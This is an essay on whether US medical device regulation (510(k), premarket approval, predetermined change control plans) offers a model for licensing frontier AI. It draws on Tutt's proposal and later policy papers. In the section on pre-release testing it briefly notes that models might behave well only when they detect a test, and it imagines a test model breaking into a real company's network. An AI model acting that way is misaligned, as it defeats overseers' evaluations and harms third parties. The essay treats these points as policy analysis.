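# Medical device regulation as a model for governing advanced AI

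## How medical devices are regulated, and Tutt's proposal for algorithms

Medical device regulation is the body of law that determines which instruments, implants, tests and computer programs a company may sell for diagnosing or treating disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it, along with a separate body of law for drugs. Both require companies to satisfy the regulator before selling riskier products, a process called premarket review. Since 2016, lawyers, researchers and officials have proposed a similar review for artificial intelligence, often under the name "an FDA for AI". They are now most concerned about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

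Most of these proposals are modeled on drug approval, but the FDA's experience with AI comes from devices, because US law classifies a program that checks scans for disease as a device. The FDA requires different kinds of evidence for drugs and devices, so it matters a good deal which process a proposal is modeled on.

### What a device maker has to show

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, which is the purpose the maker claims for it. Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, a Congressional Research Service guide, gives the definition as an article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treatment or prevention, that does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. Intended use determines whether the FDA regulates a product and how much. Image-analysis code in a photo archive could fall outside the law, but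 the same code could be covered once a company offers it for finding strokes.

In 1976 Congress sorted devices into three classes by their risk to the patient. Class I covers low-risk devices such as elastic bandages. Their makers must register with the FDA, list their products and follow labelling rules, and most can sell without review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as stethoscopes and adds special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III covers devices that sustain life, are very important for preventing damage to health, or carry a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Premarket Approval and Postmarket Inspections*. Silicone breast implants are in this class.

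Most Class II devices reach the market by 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that the new device is safe and effective. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technology or a different one that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, with data showing that it performs comparably. Sarata reports that the FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way in 2017, 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved that year. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to products on sale before the 1976 law. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine concluded that devices were being cleared this way without a thorough evaluation.

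Most Class III devices must go through premarket approval (PMA), the stricter route. The maker submits clinical data on the device itself and cannot rely on its similarity to an older device.

The law automatically puts every device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 into Class III, regardless of its risk, unless it is substantially equivalent to an existing type in a lower class. The maker of a novel device of low or moderate risk can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to place it in Class I or II. The maker must show that general rules, plus special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, the device can serve as a predicate for later devices.

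### A stroke alarm, from claim to sale

One example is Viz.ai's ContaCT, a program that examines CT scans of the brain for blockages in large blood vessels. When it detects signs of a blockage, it messages a stroke specialist's phone. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) records that ContaCT fell into Class III by default because no such product was on the market, and that Viz.ai filed a De Novo request on 29 September 2017.

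According to the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes, Viz.ai's ContaCT is for notification only. Radiologists still read every scan, and the specialist must look at the full images on a proper workstation before making any decision. The FDA's reasoning about risk rested mainly on this narrow claim. If the software misses a blockage, the radiologist is as likely to find it as they would be without the software. If it raises a false alarm, a specialist loses a little time. The reviewers concluded that there were no major risks. Had Viz.ai claimed that ContaCT could replace the radiologist, the FDA would have found it much harder to reach that conclusion about the same code with the same error rate.

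The evidence was correspondingly limited. Viz.ai ran the software on 300 old scans from two US clinical sites, about half of them with a blockage, and compared its output with the judgment of neuroradiologists. ContaCT detected 87.8% of the blockages (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and correctly sent no alert for 89.6% of the other scans. The company could compare notification times in only 44 cases, where the hospital had recorded when the specialist was notified and the software had also detected the blockage. Notification took an average of 58.7 minutes in ordinary practice and 7.3 minutes with ContaCT. Excluding the blockages that the software missed could have biased the comparison in its favor. The FDA reviewers acknowledged this but judged the gap too large for it to matter. Nobody measured whether patients did better, and the FDA relied instead on published research showing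 that faster treatment saves brain tissue.

On 13 February 2018 the FDA put ContaCT in Class II and wrote special controls for all devices of its type. Makers must describe the algorithm, test it on enough cases from the important patient groups, and state on the label where it may fail. The agency said in its announcement that later products with the same intended use could now go through 510(k), and some have. In one recent case, the FDA received a submission for Annalise Enterprise, software of this type, on 28 November 2025 and found it substantially equivalent on 3 March 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The evidence can stay much the same from one product to the next. For StrokeSENS LVO, another program that flags these blockages, Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO* page lists a study of 400 old scans in which the program caught 89.4% of blockages.

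The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices by 510(k) in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. In October of that year, a petitioner asked the agency to exempt several kinds of radiology software from the requirement, including the ContaCT type. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. It cited variable performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. So the agency did not trust later monitoring to replace a check before sale, even for a narrow and familiar kind of program with years of clearances.

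The maker still has duties after the device goes on sale, and the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* lists the main ones. The maker must run a quality system covering design, manufacture and servicing, and FDA inspectors visit factories to check it. Since 2 February 2026, the rule governing these systems has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The maker must also report certain malfunctions and any incident in which the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same set of controls includes recalls, and the FDA can seize products or go to court. A significant change to the device may require a new 510(k), which is awkward for software, and the FDA now lets makers agree some changes with it in advance.

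Drug approval works differently. Except for generic copies, each new drug needs its own approval based on staged trials, and resemblance to an earlier drug is not enough. Information Professionals Association's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, an opinion piece, lists the stages as controlled tests on animals, tests on small groups of people, and then sale to the public. PMA is the device route closest to drug approval, and only a small share of devices take it. A rule that AI developers must meet "FDA standards" could therefore mean years of trials for each model, or just a test on 300 old scans and a comparison with an earlier product.

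### Tutt's agency

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Andrew Tutt was thinking of how the FDA regulates drugs. Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, posted a draft in March 2016, and the *Administrative Law Review* published it in 2017. He proposed requiring a federal agency's approval before anyone could distribute or sell certain new algorithms. He was concerned with machine learning, in which a program learns from data how to do a task, and his examples were self-driving cars, surgical assistants and the software that runs a power grid.

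Tutt compared algorithms to drugs because both can be useful without being well understood. Drug companies often start with little more than a smart guess about why a molecule might work, and its side effects are hard to predict because the body is so complex. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treated erectile dysfunction. Tutt expected the most important algorithms to be useful but hard to predict or explain, even for the people who made them. Later proposals to license AI repeatedly used this comparison, and the AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes it.

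Courts already make companies pay for the harm their products do under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Tutt thought this would be harder with algorithms, because they would obscure the three things a claim needs: a wrong, a cause and a culprit. Lawyers have no settled idea of what makes an algorithm negligent, as they roughly do for a driver. If a hiring program turns down too many women, the cause might be a bug, skewed training data, discrimination in society that the data reflect, or chance. Responsibility may be divided among the firm that wrote the code, another that sold the data, a customer who modified both and an employee who clicked "confirm".

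From this, Tutt drew three qualities that he thought call for a central regulator. The first is complexity, which means that buyers cannot judge the benefits and dangers for themselves, as they can with most products. The second is opacity, which makes harm hard to trace to anyone responsible, so lawsuits and lost reputation correct problems too slowly. The third is dangerousness, because a program in charge of a car or a surgical operation can kill people.

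Tutt argued that state regulation would produce inconsistent safety standards for products that cross state lines, while state judges adapted old doctrines slowly and unevenly. Under sector agencies, with the highway regulator handling cars and the aviation regulator handling drones, the same algorithm could face two sets of rules, and neither agency would readily learn from the other. Each would also regulate only a small part of the field, so it would have little reason to become expert in it. The argument against sector agencies looks stronger for general-purpose models than for the systems Tutt wrote about, since a single model can now be used in every sector at once.

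His agency would begin by sorting algorithms into types, so that most could escape federal scrutiny altogether.

| Type | Tutt's nickname | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | A fixed set of instructions with fully determined results |
| 1 | Grey Box | Some randomness, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black Box | Emergent behaviour that is difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
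| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with human intelligence or better |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself recursively |

This graded scrutiny looks much more like device law than drug law. But a device's class depends on the risk of its intended use, whereas Tutt's types describe an algorithm's inner workings and capabilities. A film recommender and a surgical assistant could both be Type 2, even though Tutt says that a bad film recommendation is no cause for concern. He also wants the agency to weigh potential harm, but his scale does not measure it. The scale is also less useful as a filter now, because almost any large neural network is at least a Type 2.

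Tutt's sample performance standards are more concrete. A self-driving car would have to be shown, with 95% confidence, to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and 80 injuries per 100 million miles, figures he took from 2012 data on American roads. A stock-trading program would need a forecast, disclosed to investors, of how much its returns would vary, also at 95% confidence. A program that screens job applicants could not underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20%, a threshold he adapted from federal employment guidelines.

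Even the car standard is hard to meet. Suppose fatal accidents happen at random, at exactly the permitted rate. The chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without one is then e^(−1.13*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.65. A company would therefore need about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its cars meet the standard, and each fatal accident would increase the miles required. That is a lot of driving to require before sale. Cars are also the easy case, because the task is known, exposure can be measured in miles, and human drivers provide a benchmark. A general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent of any of these.

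Tutt gave the agency three roles, ordered from least to most forceful. As a standards body, it would issue guidance on classification, testing, explainable design, and how to divide liability among coders, distributors and users. As a light regulator, it would require disclosure. Outside experts could certify the code or training data in confidence, or companies could explain in plain terms how a program works and which errors it tends to make. In serious cases, technical details could be published even if a company claimed they were trade secrets. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) preferred to rely mainly on this middle role for medical algorithms, with disclosure that lets hospitals and insurers check the algorithms alongside the FDA.

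The third role is approval before sale. The agency would work out with the applicant which studies could prove that the algorithm meets the standard, and it could approve some uses and not others. Tutt's example is a driving program approved only for cruise control on highways. Selling an unapproved algorithm, or using an approved one "off-label", could then bring legal penalties. Penalizing off-label use would go further than drug law. A doctor may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for another purpose, and the law mainly restricts the company from promoting it that way. Penalties for off-label use also require a label, and it's hard to see what uses a label could rule out for a model that answers any question.

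### Two disasters and what they prove

Tutt briefly answered three objections he expected. The first was that it is too soon to regulate algorithms. He replied that they develop so fast that "too soon" will become "too late" with hardly any time in between. The second was that algorithms are not the sort of thing that needs a regulator, and he answered that they are, because they are opaque, complex and occasionally dangerous. The third was that regulation is harmful in principle. Tutt's response was that some regulation is inevitable, so the choice is between a piecemeal, reactive kind and a comprehensive one that looks ahead. This last answer is the weakest, because someone can accept that rules are coming and still doubt that requiring approval before sale would do more good than harm. Tutt offers no estimate of how many useful products such a system would delay or prevent.

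Tutt put more trust in history. Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing the FDA anything. In 1937, by his account, a Tennessee manufacturer dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial drug, in sweet-tasting diethylene glycol to make it easier for children to swallow. The FDA knew that diethylene glycol was poisonous, but the company ran no toxicity tests on people or animals. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, before the agency could track down the remaining stock. The next year, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale.

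The 1938 law did not specify what proof a company had to provide. In the autumn of 1960, a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use abroad, without any controlled trials. It had also distributed tens of thousands of doses in the United States, which was legal because doctors could give patients any new drug as long as they called it an experiment. FDA officials delayed the application for a year because the claims of low toxicity and few side effects did not match the results of even cursory animal trials. During that year, it emerged that thalidomide causes severe birth defects. Thousands of affected children were born worldwide, including a handful in the United States. Congress then required strictly controlled trials. Tutt sees the whole history as a cycle of crisis and response, and wants an agency for algorithms in place before the first crisis.

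The two cases support somewhat different lessons. A simple animal test would have exposed the poison in 1937, so that disaster is a straightforward argument for testing. With thalidomide, by Tutt's account, the FDA had not identified the birth defects when it withheld approval. Most American families were protected because the company had to convince the agency, and the agency could wait. This lesson may well apply to AI, because a regulator can find the evidence for a product insufficient without knowing what is wrong with it.

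Sulfanilamide and thalidomide were fixed substances that people took for a few stated purposes, and doctors could recognise and trace the damage once they looked. Congress could therefore require trials and expect them to detect such harm. A general-purpose model does different things for different users, and the harm may depend on what someone asks of it or which other software it can operate. The two cases support requiring companies to test products whose dangers a test could reveal, but they don't settle what a company should test for when nobody can list a product's uses.

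## Approval before release: what would be reviewed and what tests can show

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made general-purpose models familiar to the public, calls to license AI reached the US Senate. These proposals kept Tutt's central idea, that a company must satisfy a regulator before release, but applied it to models with no fixed task. They differed on whether a company should need permission to train a model, to release it, or to run the data centre that holds it.

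### What the proposals would license

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). A month later, Marcus's *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023) compared the process to clinical trials for new medicines. A company would submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that its system is safe enough to release. Outside experts would assess it and could demand more data. Small releases for research might need only registration.

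*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. It said that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023 but should remain an option for models that could threaten public safety on a large scale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023) compared foundation models with Class III devices and recommended one approval gate for the model itself and another for products that use it in high-risk areas.

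Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. It would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. According to the one-page outline from Senator Blumenthal's office, developers would have to meet requirements for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting to hold a licence. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the online AI policy archive AGORA, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted.

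*Certified Safe* (2024) has a much more detailed scheme, taken mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A new federal agency would run it in five phases:

1. The developer discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much computing power it intends to use. Smaller projects leave the process here.
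2. Before training, the developer submits the model's design and data, a timetable, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also forecasts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and outside experts checks the application and authorises the run.
3. During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model against the forecast, and the board can pause the run if the model is far more capable than predicted. Meanwhile the agency writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans tests for each one.
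4. After training, the developer runs the tests. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, preferably without telling the developer which. If the results satisfy it, the agency issues a "model deployment card" with the conditions of release, and any other deployment is illegal.
5. After release, the developer reports incidents and retests the model as new techniques appear, while the agency inspects its sites.

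The hard part is writing the requirements in the third phase, which *Certified Safe* leaves to others. In aviation, one such requirement is that emergency lighting works for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, which an engineer can check with a stopwatch. The sample requirement for AI is a low rate of harmful answers on a standard set of questions about social bias. It's much harder to write a requirement like that for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon.

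### What approval regulation depends on

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, wrote a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs. His paper with Carson Ezell, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it. The veto gives the firm a reason to test more than it otherwise would. It also gives the firm a reason to behave well, because its next product will need approval too. Requiring tests without a veto is a different kind of regulation. For instance, a 2023 US executive order told some developers to report test results but did not make release depend on them.

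Carpenter and Ezell drew their conditions for success mostly from drug regulation. Those conditions also fit premarket approval (PMA) of devices fairly well, but they fit 510(k) clearance less well because it may require little more than a comparison with an older product.

A regulator has to know what it is approving. With a drug, this is the molecule, and the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same one. Frontier AI mostly does not meet this condition. A customer can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or build software around it that lets it carry out longer tasks, and either can change the risk. It is then unclear whether the result is a new product, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

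Frontier AI does better on having an identifiable firm to regulate. Training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few well-known companies do it, and Carpenter and Ezell saw reasons to expect this to continue. But cheaper training methods could allow smaller developers to do it too. Far more businesses already adapt models for their own customers, and they often lack the expertise and inside information to test a model properly.

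Medical regulation is a poor model for AI mainly when it comes to measuring risk. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know how to detect it, how often to expect it and what it does to patients. Nobody has comparable statistics for a catastrophe caused by an AI model, and there may be harms nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of models with the financial stress tests run before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They consider the difficulty of measuring risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI.

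The regulator also has to be able to see testing and development. A company must register a new drug with the FDA before studying it in people. Hospitals and universities take part in the trials, and insurers help keep unapproved products out of ordinary medicine. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model on its own computers and choose which results to share. A very large training run is harder to hide, because it needs a data centre whose owner could report it. Even in medicine, the regulator does not see everything. According to one study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments to further research attached to new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008.

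Finally, the regulator must be able to enforce its decisions. An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model in another country. A developer can also move to a place with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement would matter far more for AI than it does for medicine.

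They argue that none of this is an "impossibility result". American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and approval developed along with pharmacology and statistics over most of a century. An AI regulator could likewise start with registration and reporting, and add a veto as the tests improve. They also recognize that this gradual approach is dangerous, because the first severe harm may be one that society cannot recover from. So although the lack of good tests is a reason to doubt that approval would work now, it does not show that releasing models without approval is safe.

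### A product without an intended use

The FDA could accept modest evidence for Viz.ai's stroke alarm because the company claimed so little for it. A general-purpose model has no equivalent claim. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the same model can write a company's newsletter or a propagandist's false stories, and the developer can't tell which it will be. They thought it nearly impossible to test a foundation model for every task it might do well. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that the FDA's approach translates best to particular applications, and that listing a base model's possible harms in advance may be intractable.

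A model's abilities can also grow after the review. Customers fine-tune it or connect it to a search engine or other tools. Users find better prompts. Telling models to reason step by step, for example, improved their answers. A regulator that tested the model only at release would therefore miss some of the abilities people later use.

This objection is strong, but generality alone doesn't rule out premarket review. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of general software for dispensing drugs. It serves many purposes, but regulators can still review it effectively because they know how it could hurt people. For foundation models, they lack an agreed account of where the dangers arise and how they spread.

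One reply is to review a model's dangerous capabilities instead of its uses. Anderljung and colleagues suggest asking which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. They would count a capability as dangerous only if the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. An examiner would not need to know anything about a model's customers to test whether it helps design a new biochemical weapon, so this kind of review is closer to testing a chemical for toxicity than to approving a treatment.

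This method finds only harms that someone has thought to look for, and it reveals little about whether a hiring tool discriminates. The Ada Lovelace Institute's second gate is meant for such cases. A regulator would examine the model itself for risks that appear wherever it is used, and the finished product for risks that depend on the setting. Capability tests also need to be repeated when customers get new tools, so *Certified Safe* includes retesting after release.

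Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead. Their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), offers a sample rule covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They argue that spending is a steadier basis for deciding whom to regulate than training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, was almost certainly trained with less than the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

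Their rule also doesn't need a definition of a "new model". A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and would report big decisions between those dates, whether it called them a new model, an update or a new system. The regulator could also look at things that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor protection against sabotage by employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a pill already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A model that its developer keeps running and updating is more like the bank's product.

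They point to existing legal doctrines that treat related firms as one, which could keep companies from splitting themselves up to stay under the limit. They admit they have no good answer if much cheaper models become dangerous. Their proposal determines which companies the rules cover, but not whether those companies merely disclose information or face something as strict as nuclear licensing. If Congress wanted the regulator to have a veto, the regulator would still need a specific decision to veto and evidence for judging it.

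### How much a good result proves

The calculation behind the 265 million miles for Tutt's self-driving cars applies to any rare failure. If testing produces no failures, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. For example, a regulator that wanted 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations would need about three million test conversations without a failure.

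A developer could run that many tests far more easily than a carmaker could drive 265 million miles. But the calculation works only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. Someone who wants help with a weapon may keep trying until something works, and tests on ordinary conversations are poor evidence of how likely that person is to succeed. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service with a billion conversations a day would produce a thousand failures daily.

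A regulator might compare each model with its predecessor, as 510(k) does for devices, instead of setting an absolute limit on risk. Suppose a loose version of this rule let each model be 10% riskier than the one before. After eight steps, the risk would be 1.1^8, or about 2.14 times the original, although no single comparison looked alarming. A company that released a version every three months would reach that level in two years. The 510(k) standard has no such allowance, but the Ada Lovelace Institute cites reviews that found "predicate creep", in which successive devices drift away from the use that the FDA originally accepted. Comparing every model with one fixed baseline would prevent such drift, if the regulator could measure the risk well enough.

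Testing before release assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described differences between models' behaviour in testing and in deployment as a known phenomenon in machine learning, and worried that dangerous behaviour might first appear after release. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might encourage advanced models to behave well only in tests. Drug trials often keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, because the knowledge could affect the result, but in an AI test the product itself may detect that it is being tested.

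This possibility makes a reassuring result weaker evidence, since the model might not have done the same for a real customer. It weakens an alarming result much less, so a regulator could still use such tests to block a model, even where it couldn't rely on them to declare one safe.

A model could also make the opposite mistake and assume a real system is part of a test. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that everything it can reach is a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The model might then break into a real company's computers while following its instructions. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers run risky experiments in a protected environment, or sandbox, but that helps only if the isolation works.

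Such a test might well expose a serious fault, but outsiders would bear some of the risk. A regulator that waited for the results before deciding on release could not prevent that.

### Whether review at release comes too late

Anderljung and colleagues had already given reasons to start earlier. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use models internally or give them to paid testers first. Some models may never go on sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that a rule about release would not cover, because it keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to trade on financial markets.

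The medical model leaves room for oversight before release, since a company must satisfy the FDA before it tests a new drug on people and again before it sells the drug. Anderljung and colleagues also cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly, and dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register with the US government and accept inspections.

A regulator asked to approve a model before training would have no model to test, so it would have to judge a forecast. Overall performance has tended to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how often this happens. A decision to forbid a model at this stage because of what it might become able to do would therefore rest on weak evidence, and could stop useful research, including research on safety. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first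 version of its scheme might require approval only before release, with approval before training added as theft becomes a greater concern.

A narrower check should come before dangerous tests begin, because an accident could happen during testing. An inspector can verify that a developer has secured its weights and that a supposedly isolated test can't reach the internet, without predicting the model's abilities. The release decision could then focus on the test results and specify which tools and modifications the approval covers. For a general-purpose model, the closest equivalent to Tutt's approval for highway cruise control alone may be permission to release it with certain tools and safeguards, with a new review before the developer changes them substantially.

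## Oversight after release: what regulators have learned from AI medical devices

Device regulators have already had to decide which changes to AI software need a new review. The FDA authorises a particular version of a device. The maker of a machine-learning device can often improve it by retraining it on more data, and may need to retrain it when hospitals buy new scanners or start seeing different patients. But a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. A company that wanted to retrain every three months could spend much of its time waiting for permission. It could instead leave an outdated version in use, but that isn't obviously safer.

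### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a maker describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and the first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress added PCCPs to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, as section 515C.

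The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the current 2025 version keeps. First, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. Second, it sets out a protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the scores a new version must reach and how users will hear about the update. Third, in an impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing controls those risks. This guidance is not binding, although the statute behind it is.

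Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The company's plan lets it retrain the program on X-rays from more hospitals. The company must then test each new version on 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. It may release the new version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs the program catches) is at least 85%. A similar rule limits false alarms.

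In spring the retrained program catches 368 of the 400, or 92%. The confidence interval starts at about 89%, so the company can release the update and record it in its own files. The summer version catches 346, or 86.5%. That is above the required minimum, but the interval starts at about 83%, which is below it, so the company has to keep the spring version. In autumn the company wants the program to read children's X-rays too. Its plan covers only adults, so it would probably need a new submission even if the program caught 95% of collapsed lungs in children.

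The plan should also limit how many versions the company may test. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would pass by luck about one time in 40. If the company tested 20 such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

If a company breaks its plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop sales. Congress also limited the drift between successive devices, which critics of 510(k) clearance complain about. A competitor that cites the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

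The guidance also covers software that retrains itself without a person approving each update. As of November 2024, however, the FDA had not approved any device that learns this way, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate. The agency's experience until then was therefore with updates that people prepared and released one at a time.

### The same plan for a frontier model

A frontier developer could write a plan of this kind for routine updates, such as retraining the filter that blocks dangerous requests, adding a language, or making the model cheaper to run. The developer could commit to releasing an update only if testers got usable help with a weapon in no more than 5 of 1,000 attempts and the model refused no more harmless requests than before. A regulator could check whether each update was covered by the plan and met both conditions.

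The problem arises with the most important kind of update, a new round of training meant to make the model more capable in general, because the developer can describe the method but not the result. Training the model to write better software, for example, will probably also make it better at breaking into computers. The developer can set a limit for that ability because people already know to look for it, but can't set one for an ability that nobody has thought to test. In the X-ray example, the program looks for collapsed lungs before and after every permitted change, so the same test stays relevant.

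The impact assessment has a similar problem. The X-ray company knows that radiologists will use its program on adults in hospitals, so it can work out who would be hurt by a missed diagnosis. A frontier developer would have to do this for users it knows little about. Its plan would also bind only the developer, while customers keep adding tools and fine-tuning the model themselves.

A PCCP could list limits instead of changes. The developer could make any update until a test showed that the model had crossed a limit, for example by carrying out an entire simulated attack on a company network. The developer would then need a new review. This would spare the regulator many trivial submissions, and it seems the most useful version of a PCCP for frontier models. But it gives up much of the original safeguard, because the regulator would no longer examine each type of change before allowing it,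 as the FDA does. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general recommended including "only a limited number" of changes, according to FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change*. A list of limits would allow any number, including changes that nobody had described.

### Ten principles for developers

Regulators have also agreed on general practices for AI developers. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British device regulator published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators align their rules, adopted a revised version in January 2025. The principles are not binding, and the forum cannot punish companies that ignore them, but national regulators can write them into their own rules.

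About half of the principles would suit a frontier model with little rewriting: developers should involve people with different kinds of expertise throughout a product's life, follow good engineering and security practice, and keep training data separate from test data. They should also give users clear information, monitor the model once it is in use, and manage the risks of retraining.

The other principles depend on knowing what the product is for. The data used to evaluate a device should represent the intended patients, and the model's design should suit its intended use. The reference answers used to score the model should be fit for that purpose. Developers should test under realistic clinical conditions and measure how well the clinician and the program perform together. In the IMDRF's version, even the principle about expertise begins with understanding the intended use.

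Separating training data from test data is also much harder for a frontier model than for a device trained on X-rays. A company with 50,000 X-rays can set aside those from certain hospitals for testing. But in a 2024 paper for its advisory committee, the FDA noted that developers of generative AI, which produces new text or images, typically cannot know everything in their training data. If that data includes the test questions, the model may score well only because it has already seen the answers.

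### What happened to the devices already on sale

The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices grew from 950 in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025) to 1,247 a year later (Healthcare Brew, 2025). Most use predictive models, which recognise patterns in a scan or a heartbeat, rather than generative AI.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined recalls among 950 devices that the FDA had authorised through November 2024. MedTech Dive reported that 60 of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by delayed or lost function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, and the letter concludes that 510(k) review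 may overlook early failures.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Publicly traded companies made most of the recalled devices, but they may also sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. The share of recalls in the first year would also tend to look high because so many of the devices were new. A 6% recall rate could mean that most AI devices work well, or that hospitals often don't notice when the devices fail. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, nobody may bother to report that the software missed something.

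In a 2025 request for comments, the FDA wrote that many AI devices are tested mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests do not effectively predict how the devices behave in real use, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. This is worrying even for narrow programs. A frontier model has far more ways to behave differently after release, and its developer may replace it before anyone has collected a year of data.

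### Generative AI reaches the device regulator

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency gave 510(k) clearance to UpDoc's device, which uses a large language model, on 23 December 2025. In September 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may be using different criteria. In Innolitics' account, UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol is built into it, and a clinician supervises. If so, UpDoc got a general-purpose technology through review by tightly limiting what it could decide.

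That won't work for a device meant to answer open-ended medical questions. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes.

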